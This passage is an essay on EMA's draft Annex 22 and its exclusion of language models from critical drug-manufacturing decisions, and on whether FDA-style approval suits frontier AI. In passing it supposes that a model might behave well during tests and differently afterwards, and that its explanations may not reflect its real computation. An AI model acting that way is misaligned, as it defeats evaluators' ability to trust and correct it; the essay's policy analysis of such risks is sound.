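Suppose the manufacturer wants a language model to read reports of production faults and decide whether each batch is fit for sale. The model runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor does not disclose the model's training data. Drapeau, who advises drug manufacturers on AI, argues that four of the draft's controls are hard to apply to such a model.

The manufacturer has to show that its test data wasn't used in training, but it can't inspect the vendor's training data to rule out that it contains the test reports or near-copies of them. Drapeau goes a bit too far in calling independence unprovable, because the draft allows a manufacturer to collect its test data after training has finished, and confidential reports written after that point are a fairly safe choice. The problem returns when the vendor retrains the model, especially if the manufacturer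 has been sending the vendor those reports.

Explanations are a harder problem. For the vial system, a heat map can show whether the model reacted to a crack or to a reflection. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of why it cleared a batch, but that explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the decision, and an inspector could easily trust it too much.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness. They are based on the probabilities a language model assigns to the next piece of text, and a likely sentence can still be false. A rule that returns "undecided" below a certain score will therefore miss errors that score above it. The manufacturer could measure how often high-scoring answers are correct on its own reports, but it would have to measure again whenever the model changed.

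A vendor can alter the model's parameters, hidden instructions or safety filters on its own schedule, and the manufacturer may not know when it does. This seems the most serious of the four problems, because the other test results are useful only if the model in use is the one the manufacturer tested.

### Is the exclusion too rigid?

These problems justify strict controls, but not all of them justify excluding language models as a class. A manufacturer could run a frozen copy of a language model on its own computers and set it to always choose the most probable next word, which would make its output almost perfectly repeatable. Such a model would come close to meeting the draft's two conditions, but the draft would still exclude it. A hosted model that the vendor could change without notice would fail change control even without the explicit exclusion, so the exclusion matters most for the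 language models most likely to pass the other tests.

Repeatability is also a poor guide to safety, because a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time. Drapeau points out that drug companies already validate biological tests whose results vary naturally, by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it.

The exclusion also fits badly with the idea that the harm from AI depends on its use. The draft asks whether an application is critical, but then decides by the type of model. The best defence of the exclusion is that it is simple enough for a national inspector to apply without being an expert on language models. An argument over whether a company has validated a language model properly could take weeks and end in the wrong answer.

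Human review is the most discussed alternative, and the draft already provides for some of it. A manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision must define the operator's responsibility and monitor their performance. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output.

Drapeau would go further and test the reviewer and the model together. He compares this with trial runs at sterile drug factories, where staff fill containers with a substitute for the medicine, and the room and the staff pass or fail together. A reviewer would qualify to do one task with one version of one system. The tests might check whether the reviewer, under realistic time pressure, notices a made-up reference or an unsupported claim about what caused a fault.

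This is a sensible proposal, although Drapeau's firm sells advice on qualifying staff to work with AI. He admits that people tend to trust automated systems and that a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. AIM-NASH gives another reason for caution, because the pathologists who reviewed its scores barely improved their accuracy. Before counting human review as a safeguard, regulators should ask for evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

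### Where the revision stands

The consultation on Annex 22 closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's February notes. Interviewed in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, chair of the inspectors' working group, said the comments favoured judging AI by how it is used. The drafting group therefore has to decide whether to put less weight on the type of model and more on its effect on product quality and patient safety.

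Cuddy also discussed requests for a section on training data and bias. The draft is EMA's strictest text, but it has two sections on test data and none on training data, so the objection that EMA's guidance is vague applies here.

EMA held a workshop on the exclusion on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a public first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, which focused on guardrails, or controls meant to prevent or catch a model's errors. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and what happens when they run on systems outside the manufacturer's control. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

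In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. Drapeau found no final text as of 11 August and reported that the inspectors planned to send one to the Commission in the last quarter of the year. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still treats the July 2025 text as a consultation draft.

EMA will probably soften the exclusion, since it would have little reason to spend two days on guardrails for a technology it had firmly decided to keep out. But if the final annex keeps the draft's rules on change control, most hosted language models will still fail to meet them unless their vendors agree to keep a version fixed and to warn manufacturers before changing it.

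## Whether the approach carries over to general-purpose AI

A drug factory that wants to use a language model to clear batches for sale has to satisfy inspectors about that one task. Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" would instead have a government body decide whether the model itself may go on the market, as regulators do for medicines.

EMA's product-approval system covers medicines. EMA has never licensed a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. AIM-NASH, which it did accept, is a measuring tool for certain liver trials. Anyone who cites EMA as a precedent for licensing AI models is relying on its record with drugs, because its record with AI supports only a narrower claim.

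Most people in this debate cite the US FDA and hardly mention EMA, but the two agencies have enough in common for the arguments to apply to both. Both use what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call "approval regulation", in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Both systems also include factory inspections, studies after approval and reports of side effects.

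Tests and a regulator's veto work better together. A firm that needs approval has a reason to test more thoroughly, and a firm with other drugs in development has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

### What supporters would borrow

The best argument for drug-style oversight is that it makes companies produce knowledge. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until an agency demanded evidence before sale. AI developers are in a similar position, since they know far more about their models than anyone outside and gain little by sharing what they know. Fines don't change this much, because the richest firms can budget for them, but a firm will gather evidence if it can't sell its product without it.

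Drug companies must show that a medicine works and that it is safe enough. The AI Now Institute wants the same requirement for AI. It reasonably argues that nobody can weigh a product's risks against its benefits until the benefits have been measured.

Supporters disagree about what should require approval. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications best, because a regulator can check whether a product does a particular job. It doubts that anyone could list the possible harms of the underlying models in advance, and suggests that financial regulators, who deal with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for overseeing them. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new AI agency.

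The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends two stages of approval for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. The report draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares these models with the medical devices in the FDA's highest risk class. Developers would need approval before putting a model on the market, and existing sector regulators would then approve its riskier uses. The second stage is close to what EMA already does when a model produces evidence about a medicine.

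The AI Now Institute is more convincing about what a regulator can test. EMA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for a stated disease, and a foundation model has no equivalent of a stated disease. But the Ada Lovelace Institute has a good reason for wanting the first gate too, because a flaw in one model can appear in hospitals, banks and schools at the same time, and a medicines regulator that finds it can act only on the model's use in medicines.

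### Why frontier models fit badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine what would happen if lawmakers simply applied the drug regulation system to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They find that it fits poorly in several places, starting with the product itself.

A drug's molecule stays the same, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it, but people often change AI models. A company might retrain a model on its own documents, or connect it to software that lets it send emails and run code, and either change can alter the risks. It is unclear when a changed model becomes a new product that needs its own approval, or how far test results for the old version still apply.

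An AI model can also be dangerous before its release, because thieves can copy it, whereas a drug candidate that fails before reaching the market hurts few people. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval might have to start earlier, with large training runs or the data centres that host them.

The next problem is deep uncertainty. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, know how to measure it and can estimate how often it happens. Testers of a frontier model may not be able to estimate the probability of a harm, and may not have thought of the harm at all. Red-teamers, for example, attack a model to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they mostly try what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to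 behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

Finally, a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, whereas a model that helps someone release a pathogen or attack a power grid hurts people who have never used it. A strict regulator in one country gives limited protection if developers can move to another, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would be more important for AI than they have been for drugs. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging, because Europe used to have looser rules than the United States and moved towards the American standard. In a race to the bottom, the United States would have loosened its rules instead.

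Carpenter and Ezell still see approval as something to build towards, using registration, incident reports and better evaluations to learn what a useful test looks like. The FDA's powers also grew in stages. The 1906 drug law let the US government act only against medicines already on sale. The government began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. Carpenter and Ezell also see a practical way to detect the development of frontier models, since training them takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice it.

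Learning slowly depends on surviving the early mistakes, as its proponents admit. Drug law often advanced after disasters that killed limited numbers of people. If the worst AI risks are real, the first disaster might be too large to learn from, which is an argument for requiring approval even if the tests are imperfect.

### The cost of delay

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like an FDA drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, responded with the strongest argument against this approach.

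One argument against applying drug-style approval to general-purpose AI is that it makes officials too cautious, because they get blamed when an approved drug kills someone but rarely when patients die waiting for one. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. *Out of Control* cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. A frontier model has uses in medicine, security, science and most other fields, so holding one back could do more harm than holding back any single drug. A drug also takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

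The point about blame seems right, and it would probably apply to an AI regulator too. The comparison of timescales is weaker, because most of those years are spent on research and trials, not on waiting for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell similarly say that the main cost of approval is the testing that comes first. How long an AI approval took would depend on which tests the law required. Approval before release could require two weeks of capability tests or a two-year study of effects on users, and only the two-year study would take so long that the model was obsolete before it could legally be released.

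The critics also warn that requiring approval would protect large firms. Established companies can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups and university labs often can't. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* likewise argues that a licensing regime could come to shield incumbents from competition.

Supporters largely concede this. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists high compliance costs among the limits of its proposal and suggests lighter rules for smaller companies with fewer users. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them. If so, the concentrated market that critics fear may help make the system workable.

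*Out of Control*'s last objection is constitutional, because language models produce speech and US courts are very suspicious of laws that require government permission to speak. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes instead that approval regulation would be constitutionally sound, partly because developers would have to make a safety case early and agencies could adapt the rules. Those are good features in a licensing system, but they don't resolve the concern about speech, which courts would have to settle.

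### The American bills

The US already has something like an approval process for frontier models, though no law establishes it. The White House's evaluations of these models are officially voluntary. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shut the models down for weeks. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that this might amount to an FDA for AI in practice.

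The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the informal version worse in some ways. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers defined by Congress. In the Fable case, according to Cato, the industry had no public standard for what made a model dangerous, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. EMA, by contrast, published its opinion on AIM-NASH, including the failed overlay study and the missed margin.

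*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would put the government's powers into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, comes closest to drug approval. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. In the drug system, the company runs the trials and the regulator's own experts assess the results. The MONITOR regulator would instead depend heavily on the quality and independence of these outside organisations.

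The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This addresses the worry that unreleased models could be dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

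Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it shows how a legislator might define the product. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The count includes any later "substantial modification". This gives developers a clear threshold and exempts most small ones. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, and new tools can change what a model can do without adding much to the count.

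A veto also requires enough staff to carry out the evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) looked at a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead, so the strength of the requirement depends on the centre's capacity to keep up. By comparison, if EMA runs late, a drug company still can't start selling its medicine.

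### How the EU combines the two kinds of law

The EU does not require approval for general-purpose models. Its AI Act applies across sectors, alongside sector laws such as those on medicines. A single AI tool can fall under both kinds of law, or largely outside the AI Act.

The AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts most work on a system before the system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A network that a drug company builds to screen compounds in its own laboratory fits the research exemption well, but a commercial language model does not, even if a chemist uses it only for research, because its maker developed it for general use.

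A tool that falls outside the exemption isn't automatically high-risk. The Act reserves that category mainly for a list of sensitive uses, which does not include medicines research, and for AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Drug companies can therefore argue that nearly all their research tools are either exempt or not high-risk. That argument is harder to make for a model that selects patients or sets doses in a trial, because such software may count as a medical device and could then be high-risk.

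The companies are probably right about most research tools, but a tool's classification under the AI Act is a poor guide to what EMA will expect. For example, a model that scores scans for a pivotal trial might avoid the Act's heaviest duties and still have high regulatory impact for EMA.

For AI in medical devices, the main effect of the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus was to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 August 2028, as for AI in other regulated products. The ordinary device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

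General-purpose models have their own chapter in the AI Act. Providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the model's training content, have a policy on copyright and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. The Commission can fine a provider or have it restrict or withdraw a model, but the provider doesn't need approval before releasing one.

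### A supplier EMA cannot reach

The two kinds of law leave a gap. When a drug company uses a third-party model for a high-stakes purpose, EMA expects the model's maker to have gone through qualification, but it has no direct authority over a company that only supplies a model. It can reject the drug company's evidence but can't order the supplier to open its records.

The approach worked with PathAI because drug trials were the market for its tool and an EMA opinion helped sell it. A company that sells a language model to hundreds of millions of people has much less reason to spend 20 months answering EMA's questions about one use.

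The AI Act fills only part of the gap. A drug company that builds its own system on a general-purpose model is entitled to some information from the provider, but this covers the model in general, not how well it reads pathology reports. The fuller technical file is for the AI Office and the national authorities that enforce the AI Act, and EMA is not one of them. The joint guidance in the proposed Biotech Act might help EMA and the AI Office agree on what a drug company should ask for, but it would not be binding, so it could not require a supplier to answer.

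A drug company in this position can choose a specialist supplier willing to go through qualification, or run a frozen copy of a model on its own computers, though it may still not know what was in the training data. Otherwise, it can use the language model only for less important work, which EMA's position encourages.

### One language model in two settings

EMA's methods worked reasonably well on AIM-NASH because four conditions held. The tool had a bounded use, experts could agree closely enough on the right answer to measure its errors, its version stayed the same, and EMA had a decision it could withhold. A single language model can meet most of these conditions in one setting and few in another.

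A drug company might use a general-purpose model to sort incoming reports of side effects into serious and non-serious. This task is narrow, and EU law defines "serious" to include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability, so trained staff can label a set of new reports and compare the model's answers with their own. The staff will disagree about some cases, but much less than they would about whether a model is "safe".

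The company can estimate how often the model will miss a serious report. If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/n. If the test set contains 600 serious reports and the model catches all of them, the company can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 200. That estimate is precise enough to compare with the miss rate of the staff who did the job before.

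A change of model version is less of a problem in safety monitoring than in a pivotal trial, because EMA lets monitoring models keep changing. But if the supplier updates the model without warning, the company using it might find out only when the model does poorly on its next check.

The fourth condition is the weakest. The drug is already on sale, and EMA does not approve the sorting model before it is used. Regulators can inspect the company's safety-monitoring system, demand corrections and, in a serious enough case, act against the drug's authorisation. These powers put real pressure on the company, but only after errors have occurred.

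When a developer releases a general-purpose model to the public, people use it to write essays, plan medical treatment, run companies and look for holes in software. These tasks have no single right answer to measure against, and statistics become much less helpful. To show that a serious harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, testers would need about 3 million conversations without such a harm. Even then, a model that has 100 million conversations a day could cause up to 100 such harms daily. The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, and that assumption fails badly when an attacker spends weeks searching for the one request that works.

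The developer of a general-purpose model can freeze the version it submits for approval, but it will want to improve the model soon afterwards, and its customers will add their own tools and data. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

By itself, the MONITOR Act would supply only the fourth condition, an approval that the regulator can withhold. A regulator with a veto but no good measure of safety might approve models because no one has proved them unsafe, or block them because an official is nervous. Cato's account of the Fable case suggests that the second danger is real.

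The public release would look more like a drug application if the regulator asked a narrower question, such as whether a particular version, with its safeguards on, makes it much easier for a novice to produce a dangerous pathogen. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to work on a harmless stand-in task with or without the model, and compare how many succeed. This would provide a measurable outcome and something close to a control group. It would not cover fraud, hacking or bad medical advice, so each of those would need its own test.
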